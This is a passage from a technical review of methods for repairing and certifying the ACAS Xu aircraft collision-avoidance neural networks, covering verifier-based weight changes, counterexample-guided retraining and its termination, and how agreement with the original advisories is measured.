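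The lower figure is hard to reconcile with how nRepair works. At run time, a gate checks whether the input lies in one of the faulty parts, and the original network handles all other inputs. The φ2 box contains only about one in 5,000 uniformly drawn inputs, so a network with working gates should agree with the original on at least 99.98% of such inputs. The score error is even harder to explain, because to average 1996.1 over the whole range, the scores inside the φ2 box would have to be off by about 10 million.

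Bauer-Marquart and colleagues may have run the corrected copies without the gates, or drawn their test inputs from the property box. The running times also suggest a different setup, since they report a median of 10 seconds and Dong and colleagues report an average of about six minutes. If the gates were missing, the comparison understates how well nRepair preserves the advisories. If the test inputs came from the box, SpecRepair's 99.5% agreement was also measured only there, and agreement over the full range is unknown.

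### Asking Marabou for new weights

An ordinary verification query fixes the weights and searches for an input. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix an input where the network is wrong and have Marabou search for a change to the weights. They restrict the change to one layer, so the values entering that layer are known numbers. Each weighted sum is then linear in the changes, and the problem has the same form as an ordinary query.

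Their example is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs, where the highest output wins. For the input (3, 4), the outputs are −2 and 2, and the first should win instead. With changes w₁ to w₄ to the first layer's weights, the ReLUs and outputs become

a = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5), b = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

y₁ = a − b, y₂ = b − a

The query checks whether changes of at most δ can make y₁ at least as high as y₂. Repeating it with different values of δ narrows down the smallest that works. Here, 0.5 is enough, 0.25 is not, and 0.375 is. The exact minimum is 2/7, or about 0.29, reached by lowering w₂ and w₄ until b is zero. Both outputs are then zero. A minimal change only produces a tie, so it leaves no margin.

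This corrects one input. To enforce a property, Goldberger and colleagues verify the changed network, add any new counterexample to the list and solve again for all the listed inputs together. Each input needs its own copy of the rest of the network. If the change is to the 2,500 weights entering the fourth hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, the query has 2,500 unknown inputs instead of the usual five, and Marabou can no longer make progress by splitting a small input box. Each counterexample also adds the 150 ReLUs of the last three hidden layers, so a query with ten counterexamples has 1,500 ReLUs, five times as many as the network itself.

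That probably explains the 35 timeouts. Goldberger and colleagues report correcting faulty behaviour in a collision-avoidance network, but Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, write that this amounted to three points after a few days of computing. Dong and colleagues write that the attempt to enforce one of the ten properties failed. These accounts are compatible, because correcting three points is much less than enforcing a property on a whole box.

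Checking a retrained network is a much smaller problem, so the timeouts are not evidence that Marabou would struggle with it. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* describes a later tool, 3M-DNN, that extends minimal modification to several layers.

### Solving for the weights with a linear program

If no ReLU changed between active and inactive during a repair, finding the smallest change to one layer would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, prevents such changes by keeping two copies of the network. One copy has the original weights and only determines which ReLUs are active. The other computes the outputs, and the repair changes only that copy's weights.

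In one example, the network outputs −0.5 for a certain input and should output a value between −1 and −0.8. Changing one weight by Δ changes the output to −0.5 − 0.5Δ, so any Δ from 0.6 to 1 works, and 0.6 is the smallest. With many inputs and weights, the conditions are still linear, and the solver either finds the smallest change to the layer that meets them or proves that no change to that layer can.

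PRDNN can also repair whole regions by dividing each one into pieces on which the network is linear and imposing the condition at every corner of each piece. Inside a piece, the outputs are weighted averages of the outputs at its corners, so a condition whose parts are joined by "and" holds throughout the piece if it holds at the corners.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to φ8 on N2,9 but had to simplify the task in two ways. Finding the linear pieces was practical only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten randomly chosen flat slices through the five-dimensional box. And φ8 allows either COC or weak left, an "or" that a linear program can't express, so at each corner they required whichever of the two ranked higher in the original network. (If two corners of the same piece require different advisories, the argument about averages no longer covers the points between them.)

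The repair took 21 seconds for more than 150,000 corner points and succeeded on all ten slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested it on other slices:

| Test points | Number | Correct after PRDNN | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples to φ8 | 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |
| Points where the original was correct | 5,466 | 5,466 | 4,816 |

PRDNN broke none of the correct points but left 290 counterexamples, so the repaired network still violates φ8. Fine-tuning by ordinary gradient descent on points from the ten slices fixed slightly more counterexamples but broke 650 correct points. It also raised the number of errors on its own training points from three to 181. Because the original network made only three errors on those points, the training set contained hardly any counterexamples. SpecRepair trains on the worst violations it can find, so this is a weak test of that approach.

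Only changes to the last layer worked. These changes keep the hidden layers of both copies identical, so the result is equivalent to an ordinary network with new output weights. A verifier such as Marabou could therefore check φ8 on the whole box without special support for two-copy networks.

The limit to two dimensions is also why *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) tests a rival method against PRDNN on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs.

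Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, APRNN, works on an ordinary network and adds linear conditions that keep each ReLU in a chosen state, active or inactive. In its basic form, it changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, but it can also change the weights of several layers. To repair a whole region, constraining the corners is enough if each ReLU is in the same state at all of them, because the network is then linear between them. This is manageable for ACAS Xu, where a five-dimensional box has 32 corners, but not for images with hundreds of pixels, because the number of corners doubles with each dimension.

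Tao and colleagues ran two experiments on N2,9 with the same five properties on which every tool in the SpecRepair comparison failed. In the first, they repaired the network on 24 small boxes that contained violations and also required it to give a single advisory throughout each box. APRNN took 56 seconds. PRDNN, which had to use 1,368 sampled points instead of whole boxes, took 848 seconds, and its repaired network still violated the requirements in the boxes.

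Outside the 24 boxes, APRNN corrected all 169,625 violations in the test set. But it also introduced violations at 0.60% of the almost 284 million points where the original network had satisfied the properties. That is about 1.7 million new violations, ten times as many as it removed. If both sets of points came from the same grid, then outside the repaired boxes the repaired network violates the properties ten times as often as the original. PRDNN did little better, with new violations at 0.45% of the points.

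The second experiment avoids this problem by covering the full input boxes of all five properties. Tao and colleagues divided them into 230 smaller boxes and each of those into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional equivalent of triangles, giving 27,600 in total. APRNN solved for the weights in 102 seconds, and the resulting network satisfies φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 by construction. It has the same architecture as the original, so an ordinary verifier could confirm the result, but Tao and colleagues do not report such a check.

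They also give no figure for how many advisories changed. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues argue that methods that solve for weights ignore the training data and so can damage a network. Their experiments don't test this on ACAS Xu, since minimal modification never finished and they left PRDNN out. APRNN looks for a small change, but holding the network to a single linear function on each simplex may require a large one. N2,9 could satisfy all five properties by giving the same five scores for every input, so the proof doesn't rule out a network that has lost most of its useful advisories.

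## Whether the loop of retraining and verifying ends

SpecRepair retrains a network on its counterexamples, searches for new ones, and stops when the verifier finds none. Each round of retraining can create a violation elsewhere in the input box, so the loop might never stop. In the experiments on φ2, the loop has stopped whenever the verifier was fast enough, but existing proofs that it stops cover only much simpler models.

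### One constraint for every input

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box

Here θ stands for all the weights, J is the prediction loss, and f is the satisfaction function, which is negative where the outputs break the property. The box contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop enforces only a few of them at a time:

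1. Minimise J subject to f ≥ 0 at every counterexample found so far.
2. Find the input in the box where f is lowest.
3. If f is negative there, add that input to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

If the loop stops, the result is also the best possible repair. The final network satisfies all the constraints, and its J is the lowest possible for the few that were enforced. Enforcing the rest could not lower it. This assumes that step 1 finds a true minimum. Gradient descent finds an approximate one at best, so a repaired ACAS Xu network may have changed more than it needed to.

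### Models for which the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends when f is a linear function of the input, as it can be for linear regression. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, and a box with five inputs has 32 corners. Once a corner is on the list, step 1 keeps f from being negative there, so that corner can't be a counterexample again. The loop therefore needs at most 32 repairs.

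For these models, a solver can enforce the constraints at all the corners at once, so the loop isn't necessary. Boetius and colleagues did this for small models that look up positions in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models then met their specification, compared with 58% using SpecRepair.

The proof for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit is similar. If only one input varies, the unit's output either never falls or never rises as that input grows. Starting from any worst point, one can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range without raising f. The resulting corner is just as bad, so the loop ends if the verifier returns corners.

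The argument fails once units are combined. The small network from earlier that computes the absolute value, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has its lowest output at x = 0, in the middle of its input range. In an ACAS Xu network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the box and move whenever the weights change, so there is no finite list of possible counterexamples.

### Two ways to run forever

The loop may never end if the inputs are unbounded. An example from Boetius and colleagues has one weight θ, one input x, and the outputs ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The property requires the outputs to add up to at least 1 for every real x, and J is the first output.

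At θ = 0, J is zero, but x = 0 is a counterexample because both outputs are zero there. Raising θ to 1 removes this counterexample without increasing J, but x = 1 becomes a counterexample. Raising θ to 2 then makes x = 2 a counterexample, and this pattern continues forever. The property holds for every θ of −1 or less, so the loop keeps moving θ away from the values that satisfy it.

The example depends on x being unlimited. If x could only range from 0 to 10, the loop would stop by the time θ reached 11. The example doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu properties because their inputs are bounded. φ2 sets no upper limit on distance, but the networks' general input range does.

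The loop can also run forever if the verifier returns just any counterexample instead of the worst one. This can happen even with a linear model and a bounded box. Suppose the output is θ − x, the property requires it to be at least zero for x between 0 and 1, and J is the size of θ. The answer is θ = 1. A verifier that finds the worst counterexample returns x = 1 immediately, and one repair is enough. Another verifier might return these:

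| Round | Counterexample | θ after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The sequence continues as 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), where N is the round number. Every entry is a real counterexample, but θ never exceeds 0.5. This matters in practice because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find.

### The bounded case

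None of these results covers ACAS Xu, which combines a full network with a bounded box. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop ends in this case, even when it uses the worst counterexamples, nor construct an example in which it doesn't.

Requiring a positive margin m can guarantee that the loop ends, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. Suppose each repair makes f at least m at every known counterexample, and f never changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs. Since f is below zero at any new counterexample, that point must be more than m/L away from all the old ones. A bounded box can hold only finitely many points that far apart. A lemma in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization over a network via distributed semi-infinite programming* (2022) uses the same spacing argument for general optimisation problems with a small tolerance. In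 the example above, a margin of 0.0001 would limit the loop to about 10,000 rounds.

This is weak reassurance for ACAS Xu, because retraining has to succeed at every known counterexample each time, and one value of L has to hold for every network along the way. If the weights keep growing, L grows too and the spacing shrinks. The limit is also very large. With m = 0.0001, L = 1 and five inputs scaled to a range of 1, the box has room for about 10²⁰ points.

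Rounding gives an even weaker guarantee. A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, and the loop can't return to a network that a listed counterexample has ruled out, so it must eventually run out of networks. But 13,305 weights of 32 bits each allow 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ of them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k weights can repair a network. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class.

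Later work has not settled whether the loop ends. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop gives a safe result if it ends, but that there is no general guarantee it will. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination for a related method, but the proof assumes a finite time horizon, finite sets of constraints, and a repair step that finds a solution whenever one exists. Gradient descent on an ACAS Xu network doesn't satisfy the last assumption.

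Gradient training can also stall, a problem that *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) analyses in a similar loop. If the loss reaches zero while the verifier still rejects the network, further training changes nothing. For φ2, an exact tie between COC and the highest other score would be enough to cause this. The remedy is to train with a margin at least as strict as the verifier's requirement.

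### First counterexample or worst counterexample

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the choice of counterexample matters in practice by repairing all 34 networks that violate φ2. They modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search the whole box for the worst one. Each round added one counterexample.

The retraining used SpecRepair's penalty method, with a starting weight of 1/16 and a margin of 0.0001. The labels were the original network's scores on random inputs, and the prediction loss was an asymmetric squared error like the one used to train the original networks. The Adam optimiser ran with a learning rate of 0.0001 for at most 500 iterations, stopping earlier if the loss converged or began to rise on separate validation inputs. Each network had a time limit of three hours, with no limit on the number of rounds.

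In the results below, agreement is with the original network on a grid of more than 24 million inputs. SpecAttack is SpecRepair's own falsifier.

| Search for counterexamples | Repaired | Median agreement | Lowest agreement | Median score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 28 of 34 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 0.10 |
| First | 34 of 34 | 99.5% | 96.4% | 0.11 |
| SpecAttack, then first | 34 of 34 | 99.6% | 14.5% | 0.11 |

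Stopping at the first counterexample did better than searching for the worst one, although it is the weaker method in theory. All six failures with the worst counterexample were timeouts. According to Boetius and colleagues' slides for the paper, stopping at the first counterexample was faster on 97% of the networks, and the times were within 30 seconds of each other on the remaining 3%. To find the worst counterexample, the verifier has to search the entire box in every round. If it stops at the first one, it has to search the entire box only in the last round, when no counterexamples remain.

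According to the slides, searching for the worst counterexample took fewer rounds than the other method on 79% of the networks, more on 18%, and the same number on 3%. Out of 34 networks, that is 27, 6 and 1. The six are probably the timeouts, counted as wins for the other method. If so, searching for the worst counterexample never took more rounds on a network that both methods repaired.

Boetius and colleagues don't give round counts for individual networks, but they write that no count was exceedingly high and that they saw no sign of a loop failing to end. The margin may be part of why the loops ended, since their example of a loop that never ends has no margin. But the margin can't explain why so few rounds were enough.

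The experiment also resolves some of the earlier failures. SpecRepair had certified φ2 on 28 of 33 networks, leaving N3,6 undecided. Boetius and colleagues certified all of these and also N5,3, which was missing from the earlier list. They attribute this to improvements in how the program interacts with the verifier. N5,3 needed the smallest change, with 99.9% agreement and a score error of 0.04. But Boetius and colleagues still certified only φ2 and did not repeat the attempt to repair five properties of N2,9 together.

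The 14.5% is for N2,7, and the earlier paper printed the same figure for that network. Many other figures changed between the two papers, so this was a new set of runs, and a simple misprint is less likely than it seemed. The figure could be real even though the score error is only 0.16. If the two lowest scores nearly tie over most of the input range, a small consistent shift can change most of the advisories. When the verifier supplied all the counterexamples, the repaired N2,7 had a similar score error and 99.5% agreement, so the damage is avoidable, but a certificate and a low score error are not enough to detect it.

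### Falsifiers inside the loop

On ACAS Xu, SpecAttack was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but using it for the first searches sped up the whole repair by much less. Its counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of repair or to a network that took the verifier longer to check.

The other falsifier, BIM, follows the gradient from ten random starting points. On a classifier for handwritten digits it gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, but on ACAS Xu it generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks have them. The starting points may be the problem, since SobolBox, which starts from points spread evenly through the box, found most of the violations in the original networks.

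BIM's failure matters for property losses because many training methods use the same kind of gradient search to choose their inputs. If the search finds no violations, the property loss is zero and does not change the network. This could be another reason retraining with DL2 certified so few networks, though nobody has tested it.

### Correcting the data instead of the loss

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, leave the loss alone and add corrected examples to the training data. They call the loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a term from research on generating programs automatically. When the verifier returns a counterexample, their method keeps the input and looks for the smallest change to the outputs that satisfies the property:

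minimise Σ s_i² subject to the property holding for the outputs y_i + s_i

This is a quadratic program, which standard solvers solve quickly. In the earlier φ2 example, the solution lowers COC from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises strong left from 0.4 to 0.45. ART uses the length of this same move as its loss.

The method then samples points near the corrected example, discards any that break the property, and adds the rest to the training data. This saves solver time. It also provides examples on the safe side of the property's boundary, whereas the smallest correction usually produces a tie, which lies on the boundary itself.

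Zavatteri and colleagues tested this on networks that rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are, with 28 inputs and eight outputs. One property required the network to rate mopping the floor as the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. All 30 combinations of property, network and learning rate ended with a certified network, after between 2 and 136 rounds. The number of rounds was hard to predict. One network needed 9, 11 or 136 rounds for the same property, depending on the learning rate. The longest run took 14 hours and raised the test loss from 0.060 to 0.161.

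Zavatteri and colleagues also argue that the loop ends "with high probability", because a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property and, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. Neither step proves that the loop ends. The network in the loop has a fixed size, and learning-theory results of this kind normally assume examples drawn independently from one distribution, whereas the verifier picks each counterexample in response to the current network. These results also guarantee only a small error rate, while a certificate requires no errors. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a fuller analysis to future work.

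### Marabou in the loop on a simplified ACAS Xu

*Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis by Muraro from the same university, applies the method to collision avoidance, with Marabou as the verifier. It uses HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, which leaves the intruder's distance, direction and heading as the three inputs. Its table is public, so the labels come from the table rather than from an earlier network.

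Muraro trained 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. Each has 248 ReLUs in five layers and was trained for 1,000 epochs on 53,792 table entries. In these networks, the advisory with the highest score is the one chosen. Each round of repair took a few seconds and consisted of one epoch of training, a Marabou query, and ten new examples made from the counterexample.

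The eight properties resemble some of the original ten, with mirror images added. Agreement is measured against the lookup table. The averages cover only the networks that needed repair, except in the first row, which also includes one that didn't.

| Required behaviour | Networks | Needed repair | Mean rounds | Mean loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder near, on the left: strong right | 40 | 39 | 11.1 | 0.87 points |
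| Intruder near, on the right: strong left | 40 | 5 | 13.0 | 0.43 points |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: no COC | 40 | 0 | – | – |
| Intruder far away, on the left: COC | 40 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.03 points |
| Intruder far away, on the right: COC | 40 | 15 | 2.3 | 0.70 points |
| Intruder far away, ahead: COC | 40 | 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 points |
| Intruder nearby, after a weak right: strong left | 8 | 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 points |
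| Intruder nearby, after a weak left: strong right | 8 | 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 points |
| The first six together | 40 | 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 points |

(The thesis gives the losses as fractions, such as 0.0087, but calls them percentage points.)

Marabou eventually certified every network for every property that applied to it. The longest run took 109 rounds of retraining and verifying. Enforcing six properties together took barely more rounds than enforcing the hardest one alone, because each round adds examples for every property that still fails.

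The two properties that needed about 45 rounds are the ones that conflict with the table. The original labels and the corrected examples train the network toward conflicting outputs, and each round adds only ten more corrected examples.

Some networks lost much more agreement than the average. With six properties, one network's agreement fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. Much of the loss may have little to do with the properties, since another network lost 1.1 points in a single round that added ten examples to more than 50,000. A more likely cause is that the loop stops after the first epoch that passes verification, even if that epoch happened to lower the agreement. Training a little longer and verifying again might recover some of the loss, but Muraro did not try this.

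More seriously, the boxes printed for seven of the eight properties have the intruder's heading start at π and extend 0.005 or 0.01 radians beyond it, while the networks' input range ends at π. If the program used those limits, the certificates for those properties apply almost entirely to inputs that the networks never receive. Missing minus signs would explain these ranges, and the list has other slips, such as a direction that ranges from 0.06 to 0.06. The experiment shows that a loop with Marabou can finish quickly on small networks, but the certificates need checking against the actual queries.

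### Corrected examples compared with a property loss

A corrected example gives the network a fixed target for all five scores, whereas a property loss pushes the scores only until the property holds. Suppose further training in the φ2 example lowers COC to 0.3 and leaves strong left at 0.4. The property holds comfortably and the property loss is zero, but the corrected example still pulls COC back towards 0.45. This pull helps keep the scores near their original values, which ACAS Xu needs when it averages them, but it also keeps the network close to violating the property, so small changes can create new violations.

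The two methods also differ in how they overcome conflicting labels. SpecRepair doubles the weight on a counterexample that training has not yet fixed, so eight doublings raise it from 1/16 to 16. Corrected examples gain influence only as more of them are added, and Muraro's experiment adds ten per round. Muraro also verifies after a single epoch, whether or not the network has learned the corrections. The termination proofs require every known counterexample to be fixed before the next search, so they would not apply to Muraro's loop even for a linear model.

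Corrected examples are easier to use than a property loss because they work with any training program and do not require translating the property into a loss. No published experiment compares the two methods on the same ACAS Xu networks. Zavatteri and colleagues suggest combining them, using a property loss to reduce the number of rounds.

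## How agreement with the original advisories is measured

A verifier can prove that a retrained network satisfies a property, but not that its other advisories are still good. Checking those requires a reference. Most experiments use oracle labels from the original networks instead of the lookup table, the obvious choice, because the original training data are not public. Lin and colleagues labeled their 5,000 test inputs per network this way.

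Leino, Fromherz and colleagues point out in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) that the original networks necessarily score 100% on this test. A retrained network can therefore at best match that score, even where it corrects a mistake.

### Advisories, scores and the table

Agreement looks only at which advisory has the lowest score, but ACAS Xu averages all five scores over several possible states before it chooses. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the three advisories not listed here always score higher:

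| Network | State | COC | Weak left | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 10 | 12 | COC |
| Original | B | 30 | 20 | weak left |
| Original | average | 20 | 16 | weak left |
| Retrained | A | 10 | 25 | COC |
| Retrained | B | 21 | 20 | weak left |
| Retrained | average | 15.5 | 22.5 | COC |

The two networks agree in both states, so agreement measured on these inputs would be 100%. In flight, however, the original network would turn the aircraft and the retrained one would not.

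The usual measure of how close the scores are is the average absolute difference between the old and new scores, but it can also be misleading. In Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' comparison, the networks repaired with nRepair had a median score error of almost 2,000, yet the median agreement was 87.6%. Adding 2,000 to all five scores would produce an error of 2,000 without changing any advisory, as would adding 10,000 to the score of one advisory that was not selected.

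In flight, raising all five scores equally would not change which advisory is chosen, even after averaging, because every advisory's total rises by the same amount. It could still violate φ1, which caps the COC score. A large change to one score could rule out an advisory that would otherwise have had the best average. Comparing the gaps between scores would distinguish the two cases.

nRepair's loss does nothing to prevent a common shift, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The same is true of the cross-entropy loss in ART, so its networks could have high agreement and a large score error.

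A network with a small score error can still disagree with the original advisories on most inputs. One repaired version of N2,7 had a score error of 0.16 but agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. Score errors also depend on units. If a network's scores had been divided by 400, an error of 0.1 would be 40 on the original scale.

Agreement with the table is a separate measure, but agreement with the original network limits how much it can change. Suppose the original network differs from the table on 2% of inputs. If retraining changes 4% of the advisories, the new network differs from the table on between 2% and 6% of inputs. If retraining changes only 0.5%, the range is 1.5% to 2.5%. Very high agreement with the original network therefore guarantees that little agreement with the table was lost, whatever the table contains, while 96% agreement allows a loss of up to four percentage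 points.

### What 5,000 random inputs can miss

COC is by far the most common advisory in the table. Julian and colleagues' single large network changed the best advisory in about 2% of all states, but in 6–10% of the states where the table advises a turn, so turns can make up at most about a third of the states. A network that always advised COC would therefore match the table in at least about two thirds of them.

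This matters for ART, whose mean agreement of 96.1% on the unsafe networks means that about 195 of 5,000 advisories changed. If 1,000 of the test inputs originally produced turn advisories and all the changes were among them, the network would have lost almost a fifth of its turns, whereas changes only among the COC inputs would have added unnecessary alerts without losing any turns. Agreement for each advisory would distinguish these cases, but Lin and colleagues report only the total.

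Uniform sampling also gives a lot of weight to unrealistic encounters. The ownship's speed ranges up to 1,200 feet per second, so in about one in 13 test inputs the drone is flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level. Every input in the φ2 box exceeds that speed, since φ2 requires the ownship to fly at 1,145 feet per second or more.

Very few test inputs fall inside the property boxes. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* lists the same input ranges as Katz and colleagues. The chance that a uniform sample lands in a box is the product of the shares of each range that the box covers:

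| Input | Width of full range | Share in φ2 box | Share in φ3 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 60,760 | 4,812.309 / 60,760 = 0.0792 | 300 / 60,760 = 0.00494 |
| θ | 2π | 1 | 0.12 / 2π = 0.0191 |
| ψ | 2π | 1 | 0.0416 / 2π = 0.00662 |
| v_own | 1,100 | 55 / 1,100 = 0.05 | 220 / 1,100 = 0.2 |
| v_int | 1,200 | 60 / 1,200 = 0.05 | 240 / 1,200 = 0.2 |
| Product | | 0.000198 | 0.000000025 |
| Expected in 5,000 samples | | 0.99 | 0.00012 |

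A test set of 5,000 inputs contains about one point in the φ2 box on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. About 8,000 such sets combined would contain an average of one point in the φ3 box.

A retrained network could therefore give a different advisory at every input in the φ2 box and still have an expected agreement of 99.98%. Nearly all of the advisories that ART changed must be for inputs outside the boxes, where the properties impose no constraints. Uniform agreement is a reasonable measure of these side effects, but it reflects almost nothing about the advisories inside the boxes. Measuring those requires a separate sample from each box, which takes no more computation.

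### Self-correcting networks and their 100% agreement

Leino and colleagues leave the original weights alone and add a final layer that reorders the scores whenever they break a property. For each input, the layer works as follows:

1. It checks which property boxes contain the input. If the scores already satisfy the conditions for those boxes, it passes them through unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists the sets of comparisons that would satisfy the conditions, starting with those that allow the original advisory to stay the best.
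3. It picks the first set that is free of contradictions. To test this, it treats each comparison as an arrow from one advisory to another and checks that the arrows never form a loop.
4. It sorts the advisories into an order that fits the comparisons, keeping the original advisory in first place if possible. It then assigns the same five numbers in that order.

In the earlier φ2 example, the scores are 0.5 for COC, 0.3 for weak left, 0.2 for weak right, 0.4 for strong left and 0.1 for strong right. COC has the highest score, which φ2 forbids. If the layer selects the comparison between COC and strong left, it can swap their scores. COC then has 0.4 and strong left has 0.5, so φ2 holds, and the advisory is still strong right.

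Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output satisfies the properties whenever they can all be satisfied at once, and that the layer keeps the original advisory whenever some permitted ordering ranks that advisory first. No verifier has to analyse the network, because the layer checks each input as it arrives.

The method covers nine of the ten properties, all except φ1, because φ1 compares the COC score with a fixed number instead of another score. Leaving it out does little harm here because all 45 original networks satisfy φ1, and a correction for φ2 can only lower the COC score, since COC had the highest score before the correction.

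Leino and colleagues tested the layer on Lin and colleagues' synthetic test sets and report that all 45 networks are safe, with 100% agreement. For 43 of the networks, this result was certain in advance. φ2 never excludes an advisory, so correcting for it never changes one, and these networks already satisfy the other properties that apply to them. They therefore agree with the original advisories on every possible input, not just on the 5,000 samples.

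Only N1,9 and N2,9 could have scored lower, because φ7 and φ8 can forbid the advisory that the original network gives. Leino and colleagues found no test input where this happened. The φ7 box is the entire input range, so all 5,000 test inputs for N1,9 were inside it. Finding no violations among that many random inputs suggests that fewer than about 0.06% of inputs violate φ7, which helps explain why verifiers took so long to find a counterexample. The test doesn't establish that the corrected N1,9 and N2,9 agree with the originals everywhere, because they must disagree wherever the original gives a forbidden advisory.

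In the same comparison, Leino and colleagues report that ART made all 45 networks safe, with a mean agreement of 94.4% for the initially unsafe networks and 94.3% for the safe ones. Lin and colleagues' own figures for the version of ART that made every network safe are 96.10% and 96.25%. Their version without splitting has agreement of 94.45% and 94.29%, which matches the lower figures, but it failed on three networks. Leino and colleagues probably combined the success rate of one version with the agreement of the other. If so, ART lowers agreement by just under four percentage points, rather than the nearly six that Leino and colleagues state.

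Even with this correction, the self-correcting layer preserves far more advisories than ART. However, the layer can make the scores jump at the edge of a box. For example, a network may rank COC last at 55,947 feet, and the layer moves it up at 55,948 feet. Retraining changes the scores more smoothly and may also improve them just outside the box.

The layer can also change scores more than necessary. In Leino and colleagues' φ2 example, it changes three of the five scores, although swapping two would have been enough. This happens because the sorting step can return any order that fits the chosen comparison and keeps the original advisory first, even one that moves a third advisory. The extra change doesn't affect the advisory for that state, but it may affect scores averaged over several states.

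The correction takes about 0.26 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, and running the network with it takes up to eight times as long as running the network alone. The delay is small for a system that gives one advisory per second, though older avionics would be slower. The correction time doesn't depend on the size of the network. On an image classifier with about 24 million parameters, the correction took 0.82 milliseconds.

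Backpropagation works through the layer, so a network could in principle learn to rely on its corrections. Leino and colleagues tried a simple version of training with the layer in place and found no clear advantage over adding it afterward.

### A grid of more than 24 million inputs

Boetius and colleagues measured agreement with the original advisories on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, after removing the points where the original network violates φ2. Their repaired networks had a median agreement of at least 99.5%.

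Removing the counterexamples is fairer to the repaired networks, because their scores have to change at those points, but it can barely affect the overall figures. A grid with 30 values for each of the five inputs has 30⁵ points, or 24.3 million, which fits the reported size. If the values are evenly spaced and include both ends of each range, the φ2 box contains three distances, two ownship speeds, two intruder speeds and all 900 combinations of the angles, for a total of 10,800 points, or 0.04% of the grid.

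A grid of this kind would also show where the advisories changed. A network with 99.6% agreement changes about 97,000 advisories. Even if it changed every advisory in the φ2 box, at least 86,000 of the changes would be outside the box, so most of the changes from repairing φ2 are side effects.

Yet the same grid would have no points in the φ3 box, because its smallest distance above zero would be 2,095 feet and the box ends at 1,800. Adding points evenly across the whole range is a very inefficient way to test such a small region.

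The larger test also does little to make the average more precise. A random sample of 5,000 inputs has a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points if the true agreement is 99.5%, and about 0.3 points if it is 96%. ART's agreement differs from that of Boetius and colleagues' networks by over three points, so the size of the test set doesn't explain the difference. A large grid is useful mainly for breaking the results down by advisory, distance or speed.

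### Comparing retrained networks with a table

A 2023 proposal from the University of Michigan would compare retrained networks with the original table. Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, plan to test three ways of making training respect the properties:

- An added penalty measures how far the network's behaviour is from the behaviour that the properties allow. They plan to try a range of weights for this penalty.
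- An "exploration budget" lets the network violate the properties for a set number of training steps. If it is still unsafe when the budget runs out, training restarts from the last safe weights.
- A verifier computes the possible outputs for a box, and the program then changes the weights of the last layer until all those outputs are safe.

The planned measures include the loss relative to the lookup table, the number of properties proved and the running time. The plan gives no results because the experiments were still in progress when it was written.

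They also intend to compare each safely trained network with one trained without the safety constraints. For ART, this comparison would show how much of the drop in agreement on the nine safe networks comes from the property loss and how much from training on new examples.

A close fit to the table's scores does not guarantee the right advisories, so researchers with access to the table should report how many advisories match it as well as the table loss. They would need the table that the published networks came from, which may differ from the tables that Boniol and colleagues checked.

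HorizontalCAS, the simplified system that Muraro used, avoids this problem because its table is public. Muraro's repaired networks lost between 0.4 and 2.0 points of agreement with the table on average, depending on the property.

Those figures provide information that oracle labels don't, but for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system that fixes both aircraft's speeds. Property φ2, which most of the ACAS Xu networks violate, is about a very fast ownship and a nearly stationary intruder. Agreement after repairing φ2 therefore has to be measured on a table that includes the speeds.

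### Why a network that passes these tests can still allow a collision

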